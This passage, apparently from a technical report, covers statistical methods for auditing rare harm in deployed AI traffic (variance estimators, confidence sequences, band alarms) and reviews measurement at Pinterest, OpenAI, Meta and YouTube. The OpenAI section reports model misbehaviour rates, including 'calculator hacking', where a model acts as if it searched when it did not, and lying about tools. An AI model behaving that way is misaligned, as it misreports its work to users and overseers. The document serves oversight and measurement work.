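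Anchors also become outdated. They can't show whether the grader recognises a kind of harm that appeared after people chose them, and Li notes that they need refreshing if the human standard changes. The auditor should use the old and new anchors together for a while, so that a change of anchors doesn't look like a change in the grader.

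## Confidence intervals and alarms for a running audit

An auditor who reports an estimated harm rate also has to say how far it may be from the true rate, using only the sample. The standard formulas work well for common outcomes, but for rare harm they usually give intervals that are too narrow and too low. Checking the results every day adds further errors.

### Estimating the variance

To estimate the variance under Poisson sampling, the auditor adds up (1 − π)/π² over the harmful interactions in the sample. With an automated grader, each sampled interaction contributes (1 − π)(y − f)²/π² instead. Under the near-optimal allocation, a harmful case adds about 4,800 to the estimated variance if it comes from the high-score band, 115,000 if from the middle band and 2,310,000 if from the low-score band. If reviewers find seven cases in the high-score band, one in the middle band and none in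 the low-score band, the estimated rate is 83 per 100,000, with an estimated standard error of 39.

Fixed-size samplers make selections depend on one another, so the estimate needs a term for each pair:

V̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ [(πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)/πᵢⱼ] × yᵢyⱼ/(πᵢπⱼ),

where both sums run over the sample and πᵢᵢ equals πᵢ. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, note that this is unbiased if every pair has a positive joint inclusion probability. But it can be negative. *Sampling Designs on Finite Populations with Spreading Control Parameters* (2017) also describes an alternative for fixed-size samples, which Sen and, separately, Yates and Grundy published in 1953:

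V̂ = Σ [(πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ)/πᵢⱼ] × (yᵢ/πᵢ − yⱼ/πⱼ)², summed over all pairs in the sample.

This version cannot be negative if no two interactions are selected together more often than they would be under independent selection. *A cautionary note on the Hanurav-Vijayan sampling algorithm* (2021) relies on that property to get a variance estimate that is both unbiased and positive. In the five-interaction example with a window of size two, the general formula gave an estimate of −27 for a sample of interactions 3 and 5, both harmful. The Sen–Yates–Grundy formula gives 22 for the same sample. If no other interaction is harmful, the true variance is 3.6, so neither estimate is close.

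The Sen–Yates–Grundy formula also takes more work. If eight of 1,000 reviewed interactions are harmful, the general formula requires joint inclusion probabilities for 28 pairs. Sen–Yates–Grundy requires them for nearly 8,000, because pairs of one harmful and one harmless interaction also contribute.

### Joint inclusion probabilities that are zero or unknown

Immediate decision sampling never selects two interactions that lie wholly inside the same window, so no unbiased variance estimate exists. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Conservative variance estimation for sampling designs with zero pairwise inclusion probabilities*, showed that the resulting bias of the general formula is the sum of yᵢyⱼ over all pairs that cannot be sampled together, counting each pair in both orders. For yes/no harm this sum is never negative, so the formula does not underestimate the variance on average.

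The bias is usually tiny, but a dense burst of harmful interactions can make it large. If all 770 harmful interactions of the example day fell within one window of a uniform sample, the true standard error would be 42 per 100,000, but the average variance estimate from the formula would correspond to a standard error of 88 per 100,000.

With a grader, the errors y − f can be +1 or −1, so their products can be negative and the variance estimate can be too low. Aronow and Samii add a correction for each impossible pair, again counting each pair in both orders. With the grader's errors in place of y, the correction is yᵢ²/(2πᵢ) if interaction i is in the sample, yⱼ²/(2πⱼ) if interaction j is, and zero if neither is. This keeps the estimate conservative on average, whatever the signs of the errors. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) warns that such bounds can be very loose,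 as this one is. The grader in the earlier example makes 330 errors that day, and each error shares a window with about 1,000 other interactions, so the corrections would add about 330,000 on average to a variance of 178,000. This corresponds to raising the reported standard error from 42 to 71. An auditor would do better to use the Poisson formula and check whether the grader's errors come in bursts.

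Interactions in different windows cause almost no difficulty. Panahbehagh and colleagues give Deville's formula, in which the joint probability of two such interactions is πᵢπⱼ(1 − c), if neither straddles a border. For neighbouring windows, c depends on how the border splits the interaction that straddles it. If the parts are a and b,

c = ab/[(1 − a)(1 − b)].

In the five-interaction example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, so c is 0.107 and interactions 1 and 5 have a joint probability of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.893 = 0.071. On the example day, c is below 0.0001, so such pairs are practically independent.

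When no formula exists for the probability that two interactions are sampled together, the auditor can estimate it by running the sampler many times on the same traffic and counting how often each pair occurs. Aronow and Samii calculate that more than 10,000 runs are enough to estimate individual inclusion probabilities as low as 0.0005 with negligible bias. Pairs need far more runs, because under the near-optimal allocation two given low-score interactions would occur together about once in 2.3 million runs.

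### Clustering by conversation or user

The Poisson formula gives too low a value when the sampler selects interactions together more often than independent selection would. This happens if the audit counts turns but the sampler picks whole conversations.

Suppose the million turns are spread over 100,000 conversations, and the sampler picks each conversation with probability 1/1,000 and reviewers read every turn in it. Two turns from the same conversation then have a joint inclusion probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/1,000,000. The standard error is still 88 per 100,000 if the 770 harmful turns are all in different conversations, but it rises to 344 if fifty long conversations contain all of them. In the second case, reviewers find no harmful turns on 95% of days.

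*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) adapts Aronow and Samii's formula to clusters in which all units have the same π and any two units in a cluster have the same joint probability, π₂. For an audit, the estimated variance becomes

(1/π² − 1/π₂) × Σ H_c² + (1/π₂ − 1/π) × H,

where H_c is the number of harmful turns found in conversation c and H is the total found. When reviewers read whole conversations, π₂ equals π. The last term is then zero, and each conversation contributes according to its squared count. When the sampler selects turns independently, π₂ equals π² and only the last term remains.

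Sampling turns within conversations reduces the loss. If the sampler picks one conversation in 100 and then one in ten of its turns, the expected number of reviews stays at 1,000, but the standard error in the fifty-conversation case falls from 344 to 137. Reviewers may still have to read the earlier turns for context, which would offset part of this gain.

The same reasoning applies to users. If the sampler selects all of a user's interactions together, the auditor has to treat the user as the cluster. If it selects interactions independently, the estimate for the day needs no adjustment, even when one user caused most of the harm, but a forecast for other days still needs one. For example, if 50 independent users had each produced about 15 of the 770 harmful interactions, the day-to-day standard deviation of the underlying rate would be about 11 per 100,000 instead of 2.8.

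### Why normal intervals mislead

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. Aronow and Samii prove that such intervals cover the true value at least 95% of the time in large populations if, among other conditions, the inverse of every inclusion probability stays below a fixed limit as the population grows. An audit with a fixed review budget can't meet this condition, because its inclusion probabilities fall as traffic grows.

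On the example day, normal intervals contain the true rate only about 76% of the time under the near-optimal allocation and 54% under uniform sampling. Nearly all the intervals that miss lie entirely below the true rate.

The low-score band causes much of the problem. On about 94% of days, the sample contains no harmful case from that band. The estimate then averages 68 per 100,000 instead of 77, and the estimated variance averages 95,000 instead of 232,000. For example, if reviewers find six cases in the high-score band and none elsewhere, the interval runs from 9 to 75. On the other 6% of days, a single low-score case adds 1,520 to the estimated count. If reviewers also find seven high-score cases, the estimate is 201, the standard error is 153, and the interval extends far below zero.

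The estimate and its estimated error are therefore low on the same days, so an unusually reassuring result also looks unusually precise.

### An exact bound

An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the low-score band contains K harmful interactions, Poisson sampling misses all of them with probability (1 − π)ᴷ, which falls below 5% once K exceeds about 3/π. If reviewers find no harm in a day's sample of 592 low-score interactions, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the band contained no more than about 3 × 1,520 = 4,560 harmful interactions. This upper limit equals 456 per 100,000 interactions in the day's traffic, while the band's true contribution is 9 per 100,000.

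A uniform sample, with 900 low-score reviews, would reduce the limit to 300. The near-optimal allocation has the smaller standard error because the low-score band contains little harm. The exact bound does not rely on this, so it depends only on how heavily the auditor sampled the band.

If reviewers find no low-score harm for 28 days, the limit is still about 4,560 harmful interactions, but it covers all four weeks, so the 28-day average is at most about 16 per 100,000. The limit is not much use for judging any particular day, since all 4,560 could have occurred yesterday. Even at the example's low rate, the chance of 28 days in a row without a finding is only 19%.

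To bound the rate for the whole stream, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the three bands, calculate an upper limit for each and add the limits. A day with seven high-score cases and no others gives limits of 106, 139 and 622 per 100,000, for a total of 867. After 28 days, typical counts of 200, 15 and 2 cases would give a total of 131, compared with the true rate of 77. The reviews can therefore support a useful guarantee about a month but not about a single day.

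### Why repeated inspection needs a different interval

A fixed 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned inspection. An auditor who recalculates the interval as data accumulate adds another chance of error each time. Even with normally distributed data and equal batches, an auditor who checks after every batch has about a 19% chance of at least one miss after ten batches and 32% after fifty, and the chance approaches certainty if the inspections continue indefinitely. Stopping as soon as the result looks alarming or reassuring makes the auditor more likely to report an interval that misses the true value.

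Dividing the 5% among all planned inspections is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between successive tests, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. *RiLACS* (2021) uses one for election audits. Officials can certify a result as soon as the whole interval supports it, and can keep sampling for extra assurance without increasing the risk of certifying a wrong result.

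### Building a confidence sequence

Suppose the sampler selects each interaction independently, with an inclusion probability πᵢ set from information available before the decision. Interaction i adds (sᵢ/πᵢ − 1)yᵢ to the error of the estimated count, and this term has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier. The running error is therefore a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value is always its current value. This holds however the harm rate drifts, because it depends only on the sampler's random numbers.

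A bound follows from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the sampler will miss each harmful interaction in the low-score band. Each miss multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − π/2), and each selection multiplies it by half that amount. The average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. After K harmful interactions, of which reviewers have found H, the gambler has

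0.5ᴴ / (1 − π/2)ᴷ.

By *Ville's inequality*, a gambler who starts with one unit in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. So, with 95% confidence, K stays below about (6 + 1.4H)/π at every inspection. If π varies, using the smallest value in the band gives a safe limit.

The table applies this to 28 days of the near-optimal allocation. All figures are contributions to the 28-day average harm rate, per 100,000 interactions across all traffic. The low-score band's true contribution is 9.

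| Low-score cases found | Estimate | Upper limit for one planned inspection | Upper limit valid at every inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 33 |
| 1 | 5 | 26 | 40 |
| 2 | 11 | 34 | 48 |
| 3 | 16 | 42 | 55 |

Frequent inspection doubles the limit when reviewers find no cases and raises it by a smaller factor once they have found a few. The limits are high mainly because π is so small. A low-score case has a weighted error of −1 if it is not selected and about 1,519 if it is. Because this range is so wide, the gambler can stake only a tiny amount on each interaction without risking debt, so evidence accumulates slowly.

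Betting the same proportion every time works well for a handful of cases, but the upper confidence limit would stay about 39% above the estimate however long the audit ran. Gao and colleagues avoid this by averaging over a range of proportions.

Samplers that fix the sample size need a different argument. A reservoir can drop an interaction at any time until the day ends. Under immediate decision sampling, the chance of selecting the next interaction depends on whether the sampler has already filled the window. In both cases, the weighted errors within a day do not have mean zero given the earlier selections. The auditor can instead treat each day as one step, because a day's total error has mean zero given all earlier days. The running total of these daily errors is then a martingale that the auditor can inspect once a day. For Chao's method and VarOpt, the limits in the table still hold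 at the end of each day because of negative association.

### An alarm for each score band

The opposite bet gives an alarm. The gambler now bets that the sampler will select each harmful interaction, and each selection doubles the money relative to a miss. Suppose the operator sets a limit on the average number of harmful interactions per day in a band, and let E be the number of cases that reviewers would expect to have found so far at that limit. The auditor raises the alarm when the number actually found reaches

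4.3 + 1.44E.

If the average since the start has never exceeded the limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The auditor can run three alarms, one per band, and keep the combined chance of a false alarm at or below 5% by replacing 4.3 with 5.9.

Suppose each limit equals the example day's harm in that band, and the harm doubles on the day the alarms start.

| Band | Cases expected per day at the limit | Cases found per day after doubling | Approximate days until the alarm |
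|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 7.2 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Middle score | 0.53 | 1.06 | 20 |
| Low score | 0.06 | 0.12 | 179 |

An audit with 1,000 reviews a day can therefore detect a doubling within days if harmful interactions get high risk scores, but needs about six months if they don't. The alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which could be drift in the model, its users' requests or the labelling standard.

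### What the published methods assume and found

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the *running risk*, the average expected loss since monitoring began. Before deployment, their method calculates an upper confidence limit on the model's risk. After deployment, it calculates a lower limit on the running risk that is valid at every inspection. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The operator can also compare the lower limit with a fixed threshold. The outcomes have to be independent and bounded, but their distribution can drift. When it may drift, the method uses empirical-Bernstein bounds, which adjust to the observed variance, because the betting bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider require every outcome to have the same mean.

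Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an automated grader in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their method corrects the grader's predictions much as the difference estimator does. In their main experiments, each step provides one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. To test the method, they had a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answer questions, and from step 200 they added questions it could not answer. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for labels alone. Their default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would have been slower.

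Stronger graders helped more. The average alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But using the grader's predictions widens the range of the estimate from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], where η is the weight given to the predictions. The grader speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for the wider range.

AAELI, the method of Gao and colleagues, produces a confidence sequence for a single constant rate. Its coverage does not depend on the accuracy of the graders, but it does require interactions to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Gao and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. When they estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, AAELI needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. For the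 prevalence of misinformation in a set of headlines, AAELI needed 616 labels and the best competing method needed 742.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share of a company's reported money that is misstated. An auditor draws one transaction at a time from all those not yet checked and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. The set of transactions is fixed, so the method needs no assumptions about how errors arise. But it is not one-pass, so an AI operator could use it only on stored traffic.

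In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, sampling transactions in proportion to their value required fewer checks than uniform sampling. Accurate predictions of the errors reduced the number further when the auditor also used them to choose transactions. Using predictions this way requires each one to be within a known percentage of the truth. A risk score can't meet that requirement when harm is yes/no, because the true value for a harmless interaction is zero and any score above zero is infinitely too high in percentage terms. For less reliable predictions, Shekhar and colleagues keep the value-based sampling and use the predictions only to adjust the estimate. The adjustment shrinks automatically if the predictions are uninformative.

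| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | Example or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running-risk monitoring (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Average risk since monitoring began | Independent outcomes, any drift | Alarm after a fall in accuracy of, say, 10 points |
| Prediction-powered monitoring (Zhang, Cai and colleagues) | Average risk since monitoring began | Independent outcomes, any drift, new labels at every step | Wrong answers from a small language model |
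| AAELI (Gao and colleagues) | One constant rate | Independent draws from a fixed distribution | Real datasets with averages of 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Weighted financial audit (Shekhar and colleagues) | Weighted average of a fixed set | Access to all remaining records | Simulations with 200 transactions and intervals 0.05 or 0.025 wide |

None of these results shows that a method works for harm rates below 0.1%. An interval 0.10 wide spans 10,000 interactions per 100,000, about 130 times the example day's rate. The guarantees still hold when harm is rare, but the intervals can be too wide to be useful.

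Zhang, Cai and colleagues give an approximate formula for the time to an alarm, which can be used to estimate the number of reviews needed. Suppose the limit is 77 per 100,000, the true rate is 154 per 100,000 from the start, and the auditor allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the best setting, uniform sampling without a grader would need about 20,600 reviews, or three weeks at 1,000 a day. This estimate assumes the limit is exact, so it leaves out the uncertainty in any rate measured before deployment.

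### Detecting a recent change

A running average is slow to reflect a change after a long quiet period. Suppose the harm rate has been 77 per 100,000 since launch, the limit is 100, and the rate then doubles to 154. If the change comes after 60 days, the true running average takes another 26 days to exceed the limit. If it comes after a year, it takes 156 days. The auditor then needs more time to collect enough evidence for an alarm, and this is the only part of the delay that more reviews would shorten.

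The band alarms have the same weakness. If high-score harm stays exactly at its limit for 60 days and then doubles, an alarm that has been running throughout would take about seven weeks to respond, instead of a day or two.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. The auditor then controls how often false alarms occur, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one to 5%. If the auditor starts a new test in the high-score band each day and gives each test a 1/365 chance of error, false alarms will be at least a year apart on average. The constant in the alarm rule rises from 4.3 to 8.5, and a doubling sets off the alarm after about two days, whenever it happens. In the low-score band, the alarm would still take more than eight months.

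*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which compares confidence sequences calculated forwards from the start of monitoring with ones calculated backwards from the latest data, and reports a change when they no longer overlap. On average, it detects larger increases in risk sooner. Auditors of rare harm can therefore hope to catch a sudden tenfold rise quickly, but should expect to learn of a modest one from weekly or monthly averages.

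## What measurement programmes in operation show

Online platforms have measured rare violations in live traffic for years, and in 2026 OpenAI published similar measurements for ChatGPT. These programmes show how many labels are needed for a usable estimate of the violation rate, and that outsiders can check little of the process.

### Pinterest's daily sample

The best-documented system that samples by risk score is the one Dobi and colleagues describe at Pinterest. It has run daily for more than a year across several policies, sampling content units such as posts to estimate the share of views that went to violating ones. A unit with C views and risk score s gets the sampling weight

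w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the score affect selection, and ε is a small constant that sets a floor. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, selection depends only on views. In the version that uses the score, both exponents are 1, so the weight is roughly views times score.

The sampler keeps the units with the smallest Efraimidis–Spirakis keys. The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums over the sample,

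Σ(Cᵢyᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the unit's share of the total weight. Strictly, this is a drawing probability, but a ratio needs only the right proportions, which are nearly correct when every inclusion probability π is small.

When units are sampled with weights of views times score, the views cancel in the estimate and each sampled unit counts in proportion to 1/s, where s is its score. Suppose the average score across all views is 0.1 and the sample contains 1,000 units, so the estimate's denominator is about 10,000. Forty violating units with scores of 0.8 add 40/0.8 = 50 to the numerator, for an estimate of 0.5%. One more violating unit with a score of 0.02 adds 1/0.02 = 50 and doubles the estimate to about 1%. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted units can dominate a day's figure when violations are rare. Pinterest keeps the sampled units so people can examine such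 cases.

Pinterest uses a language model that can read both images and text to label every sampled unit. The model receives the content and the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and its confidence. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model and its prompt must reach a minimum quality on a *gold set*, which is content that policy experts have labelled. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample. A machine label costs about 95% less than a human one.

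The system also records how each sampled unit's views divide among countries, parts of the app and other segments. Analysts can estimate the rate for any segment from the same sample by replacing C in the upper and lower sums with that segment's views. These estimates are much less precise than the overall one. If a segment with 2% of views had the average violation rate and its proportional share of the sample, the standard error of its estimate would be about seven times the overall standard error.

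### What Pinterest's results establish

Over a year of daily runs, using the risk score raised the share of violating units in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in policy areas A, B and C. Dobi and colleagues conclude that the score reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision. The increase alone can't establish this, because the concentrated allocation on the example day found forty times as much harm as a uniform sample and still had a larger standard error. Finding 11.4 times as many violations improves precision by at most about as much as labelling 11.4 times as many units. Comparing the production variances with and without the score would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

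Dobi and colleagues instead simulated 300,000 units, of which 0.5% violate the policy. Most units get one to ten views, and about 7% have view counts drawn from a long-tailed distribution. Scores average 0.8 for violating units and 0.2 for the rest. They drew samples of 2,000 to 100,000 units, 500 times for each size and method, and found clearly narrower intervals when they used the score. By the standard variance formula, using the score should nearly halve the width of the intervals, the same gain as from 3.6 times as many labels. That factor is close to the 3.9-fold increase in violations found.

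This test is favourable because only about one violating unit in 6,000 scores below 0.2. If instead 12% of violating units (the share of harm in the example day's low-score band) had scores like those of harmless units, the gain in precision would halve, from 3.6 to 1.8. The lift would fall only from 3.9 to 3.6, so a team that tracked only the lift would hardly notice the change.

Pinterest's system labels about 50,000 units a day in area A, 100,000 in B and 10,000 in C. By comparing two weekly averages, it can detect relative changes as small as 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.0% respectively, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The smallest detectable relative change is about 0.76 × h/θ, where h is the half-width of the daily 95% interval and θ is the rate. The daily intervals therefore extend about 6.5% to 8.5% of the rate on either side of it.

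By the same formula, 1,000 near-optimal reviews a day on the example traffic could detect a change only if it were about 94% or larger. Detecting a 6% change would take about 150,000 reviews a day.

The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, and Dobi and colleagues call it a best case. If the correlation between errors were 0.5 for consecutive days and halved with each further day, the standard error of a weekly average would be about 1.6 times what the formula gives.

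Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so it is hard to judge how far these results apply to very rare harm. If the published lifts and detectable changes refer to the same configurations, they give a rough lower limit on the rates. Under the paper's variance formula, the precision in area C requires at least about 800 violating units among the 10,000 labelled each day. Dividing that share by the lift of 10.8 gives a lower limit of about 760 views of violating content per 100,000 views, ten times the harm rate on the example day. In area B the lower limit is only about 46 per 100,000, so violations there may be as rare as harm on the example day.

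All of this precision applies to the language model's verdicts. On gold sets, the model's accuracy was within 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 score, which combines false flags and missed violations, was within 0.5% of theirs. Neither figure gives the false-positive rate, which matters most when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but in production they prefer to leave the main estimate uncorrected and monitor the error rates. Pinterest could instead use its random human checks in a difference estimator, although the paper doesn't say how many checks it runs.

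Dobi and colleagues also report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and shifts in topic account for more of the day-to-day movement in the estimates than sampling error does. When the model labels ambiguous cases inconsistently, a larger sample doesn't help, and Pinterest has to improve the prompt and have people check more of the labels.

For experiments on its product, Pinterest uses a method that needs no new labels but gives up the design-based guarantee. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of a content category within each range of scores once, then apply those rates to the views in each experimental group. This works only if the rate within each score range stays the same. In one experiment that filtered out high-scoring content, the method gave an estimated fall in prevalence of 1.03 percentage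 points, while fresh labels gave 0.70. The published values are altered for confidentiality, so the size of that gap is only illustrative.

### OpenAI's measurement of ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI uses a much simpler sampling design. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled turns uniformly from ChatGPT traffic. Their June 2026 study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking over two weeks in March. An automated grader based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the last response for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

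Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the results to forecast its behaviour. After release, they checked these forecasts against the rates in real traffic. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the measured rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given a forecast of 11.0.

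Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Even a forecast based on real conversations can be wrong by a factor of 21, and only a sample of actual traffic revealed this error.

The table shows what reviewers would have found in a uniform sample of 1,000 turns if they had agreed with the graders.

| Misbehaviour | Measured rate per 100,000 | Expected cases in 700,000 turns | Expected cases in 1,000 reviews | Chance that 1,000 reviews find none |
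|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 2,256 | 3.2 | 4% |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 1,448 | 2.1 | 13% |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 771 | 1.1 | 33% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 246 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm | 3.7 | 26 | 0.04 | 96% |

A thousand reviews would therefore usually have missed calculator hacking. But a team that reviewed 1,000 turns a day for the same two weeks would have expected about five cases, compared with 0.24 if the forecast had been right. The chance of finding at least two cases would have been about 96% at the measured rate and 2% at the forecast rate. Human review on that scale can detect a 21-fold error in the forecast, although its estimate of the rate would have a standard error of 45%.

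Machine grading makes the larger uniform sample affordable. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, $3 for a review and 0.3 cents for a grade, reviewing 700,000 turns would cost $2.1 million, while running 20 graders on each turn would cost $42,000. At that price, an operator has less need for a risk score to choose which turns to label. A uniform sample also works equally well for all 20 categories.

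Grader errors then become the main concern for the rarest categories. If the self-harm grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 50,000, false flags would make up more than half of its measured rate. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, and they define the reported rates as the graders' output.

With 1,000 reviews, people could check only part of this measurement. They could read all of the roughly 246 turns flagged for calculator hacking in about 12 hours and learn how many flags were wrong. If they used the remaining 750 or so reviews on unflagged turns and found no missed cases, the 95% upper limit on missed cases would still be about 400 per 100,000 unflagged turns, more than ten times the measured rate.

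The sample also leaves out a large part of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, employees, the enterprise product, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. The rates are therefore most representative of ordinary consumer chat with the GPT-5 Thinking models. Harm from the model editing files or running code for a business could be much more or less common.

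In that traffic, rates often varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Averages over different periods could therefore give different impressions of the same model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and correct for the resulting bias. That would bring OpenAI's design closer to Pinterest's.

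### Human-labelled rates at Meta and YouTube

Meta and YouTube have published rates based on human review for years. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples views on Facebook and Instagram, has people label the content, and estimates the same kind of rate as Pinterest. For some violations, it samples more heavily where they are more likely, such as in Groups. Meta reports a 95% range, or only an upper limit when reviewers find too few violations.

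Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026. That is 70 to 80 views per 100,000, almost the same as the example day's harm rate. Uniform sampling would require more than a million labelled views to produce a range that narrow. Stratification could reduce that number, but Meta's explanation doesn't include sample sizes or selection probabilities.

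An upper limit requires far fewer labels but gives less information. A uniform sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would be enough to report a limit of 0.04%, the figure Meta uses as an example for terrorist propaganda.

Meta's results also depend heavily on the labelling standard. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that measured adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because of changes to reviewer training and review workflows. This increase of about half is far larger than the width of either range, because the ranges cover only sampling error and not changes in labelling. The report also says that AI tools will help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards, which could cause another break in the series.

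YouTube measures its *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to videos violating its guidelines, excluding spam. Barnett (2021) describes the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned and paid for. YouTube divides views into four bands by the video's risk score, with a fifth band for videos without a score. It samples thousands of views a day and adjusts each band's share of the sample daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Trained reviewers check the sampled videos, and YouTube waits 14 days after the quarter ends so that they can correct mistakes.

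Barnett tested the method on a hypothetical population with a violation rate of 0.20%. With 4,000 reviews a day, the standard error was 0.054 percentage points. A uniform sample of the same size would have a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, and would need about 1.7 times as many reviews to match the precision of sampling by score band. The gain is smaller than on the example day because the score is weaker, with only a quarter of the violations in its top 1% of views.

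Averaging 91 such days gives a margin of error of about 0.011 percentage points. YouTube reported a margin of 0.010 points for the first quarter of 2021, when its estimated rate was 0.18%, so an outsider can at least confirm that the published margin is plausible.

The definition affects YouTube's figures too. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the rate in 2025.

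### What outside reviewers examined

Outside reviewers have assessed both companies' programmes, but mostly from the companies' own descriptions. In 2018 Facebook set up a group of experts in statistics, criminology and governance. Plumb (2019) reports in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group found the metrics reasonable and judged the company's checks on review accuracy well designed, "if executed as described". Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) adds that the group was not set up to audit data labelling and did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

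According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), the accounting firm EY examined the company's controls and its calculation of the figures for the last quarter of 2021, and concluded that management's statements about both were fair. But EY gave no assurance about how Meta identified or labelled violations, and expressed no opinion on the appendix that describes the sampling method and says that at least two people review every sample. By 2025, Meta's public explanation said only that two people "may" review a sample.

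Barnett endorsed YouTube's statistical method without access to its data or code, and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews. In his conclusion, he also misstates the main result, the violation rate, as about 0.01%. That figure is the margin of error, and his table gives the rate as 0.18%.

These reviews support the companies' choice of method, and EY's also supports the calculation. None had independent reviewers relabel a random sample, which is the most direct way to check the published rates.

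### Records for outside verification

No AI developer appears to publish harm rates from human-reviewed traffic together with the selection probabilities. OpenAI comes closest, but it uses machines to grade its sample. Its other published figures are even less suitable. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update reduced undesirable responses in mental-health conversations in production traffic by 65%, which is a relative change, not a harm rate. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports error rates on deliberately difficult cases and states that they don't represent average traffic.

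The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* argues that AI companies could report how often harms occur by running a largely automated analysis of a small sample. The sample can be small compared with the traffic, but Pinterest and OpenAI still needed tens or hundreds of thousands of labels.

Outsiders without access to a model's real traffic can test it on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Of the misbehaviour rates predicted this way, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real traffic. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Such a test can separate common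 failures from rare ones, but it can't verify a published rate of 77 per 100,000.

To do that, an auditor would need the following records from the operator.

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Frame counts: daily interactions by score band, and the number excluded for each reason | How much traffic the audit missed, and whether the weights add up to the rest |
| A log of every eligible interaction's identifier, time, score, π and selection decision | Whether the sampler followed its rules |
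| The random seed, the sampler's code and the classifier version | Whether a rerun selects the same interactions |
| Every verdict, including disagreements and abandoned reviews | Whether the reported rate follows from the reviews |
| Label rules: the harm definition, reviewer instructions and grader prompts, with dates | Whether independent reviewers reach the same verdicts |

For each run, Pinterest stores the sampled items with their weights, and the labels with the versions of the model, prompt and policy that produced them.

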